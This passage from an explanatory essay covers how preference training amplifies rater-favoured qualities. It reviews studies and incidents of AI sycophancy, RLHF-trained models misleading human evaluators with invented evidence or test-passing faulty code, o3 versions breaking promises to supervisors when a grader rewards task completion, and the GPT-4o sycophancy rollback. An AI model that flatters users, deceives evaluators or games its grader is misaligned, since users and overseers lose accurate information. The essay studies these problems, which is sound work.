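Take a quality that raters choose 55% of the time and that appears in 10% of the original model's responses, with β at 0.1. The starting odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The bracket is 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and raising it to the tenth power gives 7.4. The new odds are 0.83, which is a rate of about 45%. Other preferences and penalties give these rates, all starting from 10%:

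| Raters choose the quality | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 8% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 52% of the time | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| 55% of the time | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 60% of the time | 14% | 86% | 99.7% |

The top row could describe an honest hedge, which almost disappears because raters slightly dislike it. The table also shows why it matters so much when the reward model exaggerates a preference. If raters choose a quality 55% of the time but the reward model scores it as if they chose it 60% of the time, the final rate at β = 0.1 is 86% instead of 45%.

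Raters gain very little even though the model uses the quality more than four times as often. If they compared the trained model (45%) with the original (10%), most pairs would not differ on this quality, and the trained model would win about 51.8% of the time. A small trial could easily miss that improvement.

Real training usually stops before it reaches this ideal result, and developers may rescale the scores, so a β of 0.1 can be a strong penalty in one system and a weak one in another. Responses that share a quality also differ in other ways. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) account for these differences in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They show that agreement with a false claim becomes more common when the average of e^(score/β) is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. When the penalty is heavy, this depends on which kind of reply has the higher average score,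 but when it is light, the few replies with the highest scores can outweigh all the others.

The strength of training can make a large difference. Suppose 10% of a model's replies agree with the user and the rest correct them. Nine in ten of the agreeing replies are tactful, and each beats a correction 60% of the time. The other one in ten is gushing and wins only 2% of the time. The gushing replies pull the average score for agreement slightly below the score for a correction (by 0.02), so very gentle training would make agreement a little rarer. Stronger training, at β = 0.1, nearly eliminates the gushing replies but makes the tactful ones much more common, and agreement rises from 10% to 85%. Raters who reliably reject obvious flattery could still end up with a model that flatters them in ways they don't notice.

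Shapira and colleagues then looked for this effect in public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger number of attempts made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

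The same reward model can encourage correction on most questions and agreement on a large minority. The researchers had told the model whether to agree, so its unprompted replies might score differently. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any reply that agrees with a false claim, a remedy they derived mathematically but didn't test. In the example with a 55% preference, subtracting 0.20 would cancel the raters' preference and keep the rate of such replies at 10%. But this needs a program that can recognise both agreement and falsehood. Agreement is often implicit, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

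### Scores that rise while quality falls

In these calculations, training gives raters more of something they actually prefer. A separate problem arises when the reward model mispredicts their preferences. Training then reinforces responses that score highly because of the reward model's errors, along with responses that raters would like. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) describes the standard experiment. Paying people to judge responses throughout training would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained a language model to score highly on the smaller ones. As training continued, the scores from the smaller model kept rising, while those from the large model rose at first, levelled off and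 then fell.

When the researchers picked the best of many responses, the improvement by the large model's standard roughly followed

improvement = d × (a − b × d)

where d measures how far the responses have moved from the original model (it is the square root of the average logarithm in the drift penalty). The constants a and b depend on the smaller reward model. The improvement peaks when d equals a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training pairs made the curve more favourable. A developer who sees only the smaller model's score has no sign that the peak has passed.

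The large reward model was a substitute for people, who also have blind spots. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied these in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on reading comprehension and programming tasks, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. RLHF made the answers more convincing without making them more correct. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 on the programming task.

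Some of the trained models' wrong answers cited cherry-picked or invented evidence. Some of their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people were likely to run. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. With more time, people might have caught more of these errors, but raters don't always use the time they have, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* showed.

### Whether the habit spreads

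A habit is most likely to cause harm if a model learns it on prompts where it is welcome and then shows it where it isn't welcome. In a related experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI judge in place of raters to test whether instructions to reward a pleasant-sounding value could make a model sycophantic.

The researchers started with 3,602 values that assistants express in real conversations. They chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, because these were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. Claude Opus then wrote two sets of grading instructions for each value, one prioritising it and the other its opposite. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but Claude wrote some instructions that came close to calling for it. For social harmony, it told the judge to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually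 wrong".

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on each set of instructions. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several responses to a prompt and converts the judge's scores into

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation can give a judge's slight preferences a lot of influence. Four responses with scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 get the same advantages as four with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 9.

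After 1,000 training steps, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the models on messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Models trained to prioritise one of the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for models trained to prioritise the opposite values, a gap of 2.95 points. A model trained with a neutral judge was in between, at 37.89%. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness (5.98 points). The overall gap had grown from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, with no sign of levelling off.

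The effect is consistent but small, considering how openly some of the instructions rewarded agreement. Twenty randomly chosen values moved sycophancy in both directions, so judging by human values doesn't generally make a model sycophantic. The experiment also can't separate the spread of a habit from direct reward, because users in Arena and HH-RLHF sometimes make false claims and the judge may have rewarded agreeing with them. A clearer test would be to train a model only on conversations in which the user is right and then measure how it responds to users who are wrong.

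Training could also teach a model to do whatever it expects its grader to reward, which is much broader than agreement. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that taught capabilities and included no safety training.

A model that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the two agree. To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained the copies on invented documents with opposite messages. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these were swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor:

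| Version of o3 | Promise broken when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what the documents said about the grader. To check whether later versions simply follow any document more closely, Højmark and colleagues tested harmless preferences about coding style. Over 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences gained influence during training, while the balance between other authorities changed little.

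They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on its tasks for a higher reward. The grader's supposed preferences shifted this version's behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it has learned about its grader. It is weaker evidence about ordinary chat, because the o3 run focused on capabilities rather than what raters like. The researchers note that a model may seek its grader's approval on some kinds of task and not others. If training on raters' choices had a similar effect, an assistant that had learned that people like agreement might agree with them on subjects that never came up in training. None of these experiments tested that directly, so the fourth premise has the weakest support.

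### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described a case in which several of these problems may have occurred together. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had recognised that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

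OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably part of the problem, because such ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies.

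The formula for the best policy shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a sycophantic reply 0.3 lower than an honest one, and user ratings score it 0.6 higher. If user ratings make up a tenth of the total, the sycophantic reply scores 0.21 lower overall, and training at β = 0.1 reduces sycophancy from 10% to about 1%. If they make up half, it scores 0.15 higher, and sycophancy rises from 10% to about 33%. The result can therefore reverse without a change in either signal.

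OpenAI's standard tests before the release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. A model trained to earn approval should do well in a test of approval, whether it helps users or flatters them. The testers' doubts should have counted for more because they came from a different kind of evidence.

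OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and hasn't shown that user ratings caused the change. To find out, it would have to train the same model with and without the ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

### Tone after the rollback

Users next complained that the model was too formal, soon after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI added touches such as "Good question" and reported that internal tests found no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. In November it made the model even warmer, explaining in *GPT‑5.1* that users wanted an AI that was "enjoyable to talk to" as well as smart. It also let them choose from more styles, including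 "Friendly", "Candid" and "Efficient", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025).

An earlier campaign had persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, and users protested again when the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, partly because they found its replacement cold. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported OpenAI's figure that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o each day. That would be half a million people if ChatGPT had only the 500 million weekly users it reported in April 2025. Many people can therefore feel strongly about a model that almost all users have abandoned, so complaints are a poor guide to what most users want.

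OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a series of smaller changes to ChatGPT's everyday models in 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 22 January | A more conversational tone that adapts better to context |
| 10 February | A more "measured and grounded" tone, with the most important information first |
| 3 March | Fewer unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
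| 28 May | Fewer responses that are too long or have too many bullet points |

Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) adds that an update in early May cut unnecessary emojis. Length, lists and emojis have all tended to win votes when people compare two responses, yet OpenAI has had to reduce all three. Both can be true because someone can prefer the reply with a list 55% of the time without wanting lists in 86% of replies, and may only tire of them after seeing hundreds. But the release notes don't explain how the models acquired these habits, so raters' choices are only one possible cause.

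OpenAI has worked on accuracy as well as a pleasanter tone. In its internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. In August 2026 it also clarified its guidelines on how models should handle false or unsupported premises. By October it was putting more emphasis on ChatGPT contradicting users when they are wrong, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report. But *FIGS* still found GPT-6 Astra to be among the models that were often sycophantic.

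Corrections can also go too far. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, December 2026) reported that some users had complained because ChatGPT no longer used their names unless asked. OpenAI admitted that it had overcorrected, and blamed its own instruction to an earlier model to use names less often. A habit can therefore become too strong even when a reward model doesn't contribute to it.

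## How the rating task changes what is rewarded

Companies can change what training rewards before they fit a reward model, by changing the task they give raters. Several of the preferences described so far grew, shrank or reversed when raters answered a different question or saw more of a conversation. Few studies change only one part of the task at a time, so it is often hard to say which part was responsible.

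### What the guidelines ask for

Anthropic simply asked its workers to choose the "more helpful and honest" response. Nvidia gave raters much more detailed rules for two later preference datasets, HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) and HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025).

| | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Top priorities | Following the user's instructions, then correctness | Overall helpfulness, then correctness |
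| Fact-checking | Search the internet when unsure | Search engine allowed, AI tools banned |
| No definite answer exists | Prefer the response that expresses uncertainty | Generally prefer the response that addresses the uncertainty |
| The user's premise is false | Prefer the response that pushes back | Generally prefer the response that addresses the mistake |
| Length | Penalise padding; the shorter response wins a tie | Usually ignore it; the shorter response wins a tie |

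Both sets of rules favour correction and well-placed caution, which raters elsewhere have often overlooked or marked down. It is less clear whether the rules change many choices. The tie-break on length applies only when two responses are equal in every other way, and a longer response nearly always contains something extra. In the HelpSteer2 guidelines' own example of a slight preference, which compares two correct explanations of photosynthesis, the preferred one is about twice as long, partly because it "gives additional facts".

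Raters also had to explain their choices. An AI model that read the HelpSteer2 explanations found stylistic qualities such as friendliness in 5.9% of them and agreement with the user's views in only about 0.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance. But few people would write that they picked a response because it flattered the user. The guidance also told raters which qualities were supposed to count, so it would probably have shaped their explanations even if it had no effect on their choices.

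Raters mentioned length despite the rules, so it provides a partial check. In HelpSteer3, 31.2% of explanations contain a word such as "concise" or "detailed", compared with 46.5% in HelpSteer2, where explanations are more than twice as long. These counts are rough, because the HelpSteer2 paper reports only 4.0% for what appears to be the same list of words. "Detailed" can also be praise for completeness, which the rules allow.

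The best evidence that careful collection matters comes from reward models. On a hard section of RewardBench, a test of whether a model picks the better of two responses, large models trained on HH-RLHF scored no more than 60%, while one trained on the original HelpSteer2 ratings scored above 80%. However, the two datasets differed in their prompts, responses and raters as well as their instructions. Each HelpSteer2 response had at least three raters, while each HH-RLHF pair had one. To isolate the effect of the instructions, a company would have to give two groups of raters the same pairs but different instructions.

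Some of the agreement among Nvidia's raters comes from filtering the data. Agreement in HelpSteer2 was 0.49 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers dropped outlying judgements, pairs with wide disagreement and pairs with no clear winner. The filtering gives a reward model cleaner data, but it also removes many of the cases where reasonable people differ.

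Rules can also exclude whole subjects. HelpSteer3's raters had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, a rule that might well have excluded the question about the coffee stall. A reward model trained on those pairs would have to extrapolate from other subjects how much people value accuracy when their savings are at stake.

### Who is choosing

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compares groups of raters using an earlier stage of Prolific's HUMAINE study. That stage covered 28 models and 23,404 people in the UK and US. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Chance affects rankings within any group,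 but it should have affected the political and ethnic groups too, so the larger shifts by age are probably real.

Raters' nationality also matters a little. In the later HUMAINE data, Prolific found that models with more substance than style ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while more stylish models ranked higher in the UK by about the same amount.

The company also says that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge, but that figure applies to how much raters write in optional comments. How raters weigh one quality against another was also almost unrelated to demographic group. Demographic differences can still affect the ranking because many models in the middle are nearly tied. A preference too weak to predict any one person's vote can move a model several places when thousands of people share it.

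Differences between individuals can be larger. An estimated 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs to lists, and no other feature divided raters as much. Movva and colleagues tried to use this by learning each rater's taste for paragraphs from up to 16 of that rater's conversations, but this improved predictions of the rater's other choices by only about 1%. Personalizing responses this way takes little effort and is fairly safe, since a wrong guess only produces an unwanted list.

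Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) conclude in *Personalized Benchmarking* that many users' preferences bear little resemblance to the consensus. They ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry formula and 0.43 with Elo, a rating method from chess.

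I would expect much of this divergence to be noise.

The average user wrote 59 prompts for a pool of 20 models, so each model appeared only about six times. If a model wins its only two contests, the Bradley–Terry fit pushes its score as high as the software allows. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it a little after each vote. This may be why the two methods disagree so much about the same votes. With so few votes, a person who shares the crowd's tastes could still end up with a ranking unlike the crowd's. Splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of that difference is stable.

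People don't always agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small version of the repeat test that Prolific is planning. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, chance could move that figure by about 11 points.

A repeat rate of 68% puts rough limits on how well anyone could predict such choices. Suppose that in every comparison the rater has an 80% chance of picking one particular response. Two independent choices then match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a perfect predictor would be right 80% of the time. But raters might instead have a fixed preference in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the other 64%. Their choices would still match 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%), but a perfect predictor would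 be right only 68% of the time. If HUMAINE's raters are about this consistent, their inconsistency could explain nearly all of the 66% limit on predicting their choices, or it could leave room to improve predictions by as much as 14 percentage points.

Expertise should help raters most in judging accuracy, but few studies directly compare experts with lay raters. HelpSteer3 required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for coding questions. Raters' explanations mentioned correctness more often for science (62.4%) than for general requests (49.4%), though this may only be because facts matter more in a chemistry answer than in a story. The dataset doesn't show how lay raters would have judged the same pairs. Presentation clearly affects experts too, since the programmers who compared ChatGPT with Stack Overflow missed many errors and length swayed the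 lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. A proper test would give experts and lay people the same pairs of right and wrong answers, matched for style, and count how often each group picked the right one.

### How much raters read

Guidelines and expertise help only if raters read the part of the response that matters. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked what raters read by blurring the text and having them uncover it by moving a mouse. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, using instructions adapted from the dataset's original ones.

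Raters seldom skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. They may have stopped reading because they had already decided against it, or they may have rejected it because they never reached its best part. Either way, raters are more likely to miss important information if it comes at the end. If a reply to the coffee-stall owner discusses licences and machines for three paragraphs before mentioning the rent, raters could miss that point and prefer a reply that leaves it out.

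Raters reread a section in 54% of trials, and 74% of those who did so ended on the response they then chose. This looks more like confirming a choice than looking for reasons against it. Still, raters who reread were more likely to agree with each other, while those who went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree, probably because the choice was hard.

Agreement between raters did not depend on how much of the text they uncovered. This is only mildly reassuring, because raters who all skip the same warning will still agree. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of each response, but they didn't test this. The blurred screen also slowed people down, so raters who see the text without it may read differently.

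HUMAINE gives people more to judge by, because they must exchange at least three messages with both models, which typically takes about 15 minutes. Under these conditions, a response one standard deviation more verbose had 4% lower odds of being chosen, after adjusting for which model wrote it. An AI model judged verbosity, so the measure may reflect padding more than word count. Still, the result differs from those on Arena and Compar:IA, where people preferred longer responses.

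Raters still rewarded flattery after more exposure, however. After adjustment for model strength, a response one standard deviation more sycophantic had 12% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to about 53%. Without the adjustment, its odds were 33% higher, and a reward model trained on the pooled choices could learn this larger effect.

### What people say they want

People seem to value different qualities when asked about AI in general. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked to set out core principles for an AI. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, more than twice as often as anything else. Many participants also wanted the AI to admit when it was unsure, and 18% objected to it being biased or trying to influence them.

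Respondents meant different things by truth. Some wanted expert sources, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted facts that others might find offensive. Answers averaged only 40 words, so respondents who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. They were also divided over whether an AI should seem human. Of the 229 people who mentioned this, 57% wanted it and 33% didn't.

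PRISM's participants also rated actual responses, giving higher scores to longer replies and almost no credit for cautionary phrases. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that models still invent facts partly because current training fails to identify what people really want. A simpler explanation is that participants wanted the truth but couldn't tell which reply contained it. They could also want an honest "I don't know" in principle and still prefer an answer when one seems available.

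In one experiment in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 71 people each made five choices between a false answer and a true but uninformative one. They chose the false answer 69.6% of the time, which was reasonable if they couldn't tell that it was false.

Two other experiments in the study compared answers whose falsehoods were marked with answers whose falsehoods weren't. In the first, people significantly preferred the unmarked version. In the second, a group of 75 people had to verify particular sentences from the version they preferred, and they split almost evenly, with 51% choosing the unmarked version. Having to check facts may have made them care more about accuracy, or the marks may have saved them work. Requiring raters to verify sentences is a limited remedy, because it takes extra time and about half the choices still went to the unmarked version.

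### Feedback after the outcome

Raters could judge advice better if they knew how it had turned out. *RLHS* (2025) tried this with people who consulted an AI about a purchase. They decided whether to buy, rated their satisfaction, learned more about the consequences, and rated their satisfaction again.

Among participants who used a model trained with ordinary RLHF on immediate feedback, satisfaction fell sharply between the first and second ratings. There was no detectable fall among those who used a model trained with hindsight simulation, in which feedback comes after a simulated outcome of the advice. First ratings of the hindsight-trained model also correlated with how much participants had actually benefited. No such correlation was detectable for the ordinary model, so its first ratings were a poor guide to whether it was helping people.

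The simulation avoids a long wait for real outcomes, but the feedback is only as good as the simulated future. A purchase is also an unusually easy case. The owner of a coffee stall might need a year to discover that the plan was bad, and a sunny summer could make bad advice look good. For questions like this, a rater who can see the missing £300 today may be a better judge than an owner who reports back later.

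### Separate scores and rubrics

Another remedy is to ask raters to score each quality separately. A rater could then give the warm coffee-stall reply a high score for tone and a low one for accuracy, and the developer could decide how much each should count. This works only if the rater notices the rent, since someone who misses it will probably score the reply highly for both.

In HUMAINE, raters make four separate comparisons and also choose an overall winner. In the data that Petrova and colleagues analysed, raters declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but only 10% of the time overall. Most everyday conversations contain little that would test an assistant's ethics. A developer who wants to know whether raters value correction would need prompts that contain mistakes, as well as an extra question on the form.

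Rating each quality separately adds most when the answers conflict. Prolific found that in about 42% of votes, the overall winner also won on every quality, with at most one tie. In about 17%, the loser won on at least one quality, as when someone preferred the friendlier reply but trusted the other one more. These people were less eager to use the winner again (4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.52). An ordinary preference pair records both kinds of win the same way.

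Nvidia's first dataset allows a direct comparison, because its raters gave scores as well as choices for the same responses. The resulting reward models did about equally well on RewardBench:

| Trained on | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Scores for five qualities | 92.4 |
| Scores for helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Choices alone | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strong preferences counting for more | 92.7 |
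| Helpfulness scores first, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Scoring five qualities instead of one didn't produce a more accurate reward model, though it gave developers more to inspect. Training a judge to write out raters' explanations before choosing led to a lower RewardBench score than training it on the choices alone (88.1 against 90.0). Nvidia's researchers later stopped using RewardBench, partly because top models had nearly reached its maximum, so small differences in its scores may mean little.

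Detailed scoring also takes a lot of work. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, each rater scores two responses on five qualities, explains both helpfulness scores in 50 to 250 words, and then chooses between the responses and justifies the choice. With at least three raters per pair, one label can require 30 scores and six helpfulness explanations.

### AI judges in place of people

AI judges can fill in long forms much more cheaply than people. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 of them compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate qualities, to find out why they disagree. Excluding two judges that were heavily influenced by the order of the responses, judges who picked different winners still agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given quality. The judges mostly saw the same differences but weighted them differently. Gemma-3-27B, for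 example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

Agreement was much lower on factual accuracy (64.2%) and on whether the final answer was correct (66.0%). This is partly because the researchers only compared cases where two judges picked different winners, and judges who agree about the facts will often pick the same one. But the low agreement also means that a panel of AI judges can't be relied on to settle the facts when its members disagree.

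Seven human raters in the study judged 23 cases. On the 21 cases where AI judges had disagreed, the human raters agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time and on individual qualities 92.8% of the time. The AI judges showed a similar pattern, so people and AI judges may differ mainly in what they prioritise. The sample is far too small to show which priorities differ, but other studies give better clues. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, AI judges favoured sycophantic replies more than people did.

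If priorities are the main difference, developers can try to adjust them directly. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons of individual qualities and learned new weights for them from a dataset's existing labels. They compared this with a light form of fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the judge's original ones unchanged. Averaging the four judges they tested both ways gives:

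| Method | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 67.1% |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 67.0% |
| New weights, 256 labels per dataset | 70.3% |
| Fine-tuning, all training labels | 72.6% |
| New weights, all training labels | 71.9% |

Learning new weights worked better than fine-tuning when labels were scarce, but fine-tuning did slightly better on average when all the labels were used. The researchers also tried a rubric, which listed the six most important qualities in the judge's instructions but did not specify how much each should count. Learning weights for the same six qualities gave better results than the rubric for three judges and almost the same results for the fourth.

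The full method takes 174 calls to the judge for every pair of responses, because it checks 87 qualities with the responses in both orders. The new weights also reproduce whatever preferences the labels contain, good or bad. The preferred responses tended to be wordier in one of the 17 datasets, Nectar, and less wordy in another, PPE Best-of-K, so the same procedure could teach a judge to favour long answers or short ones.
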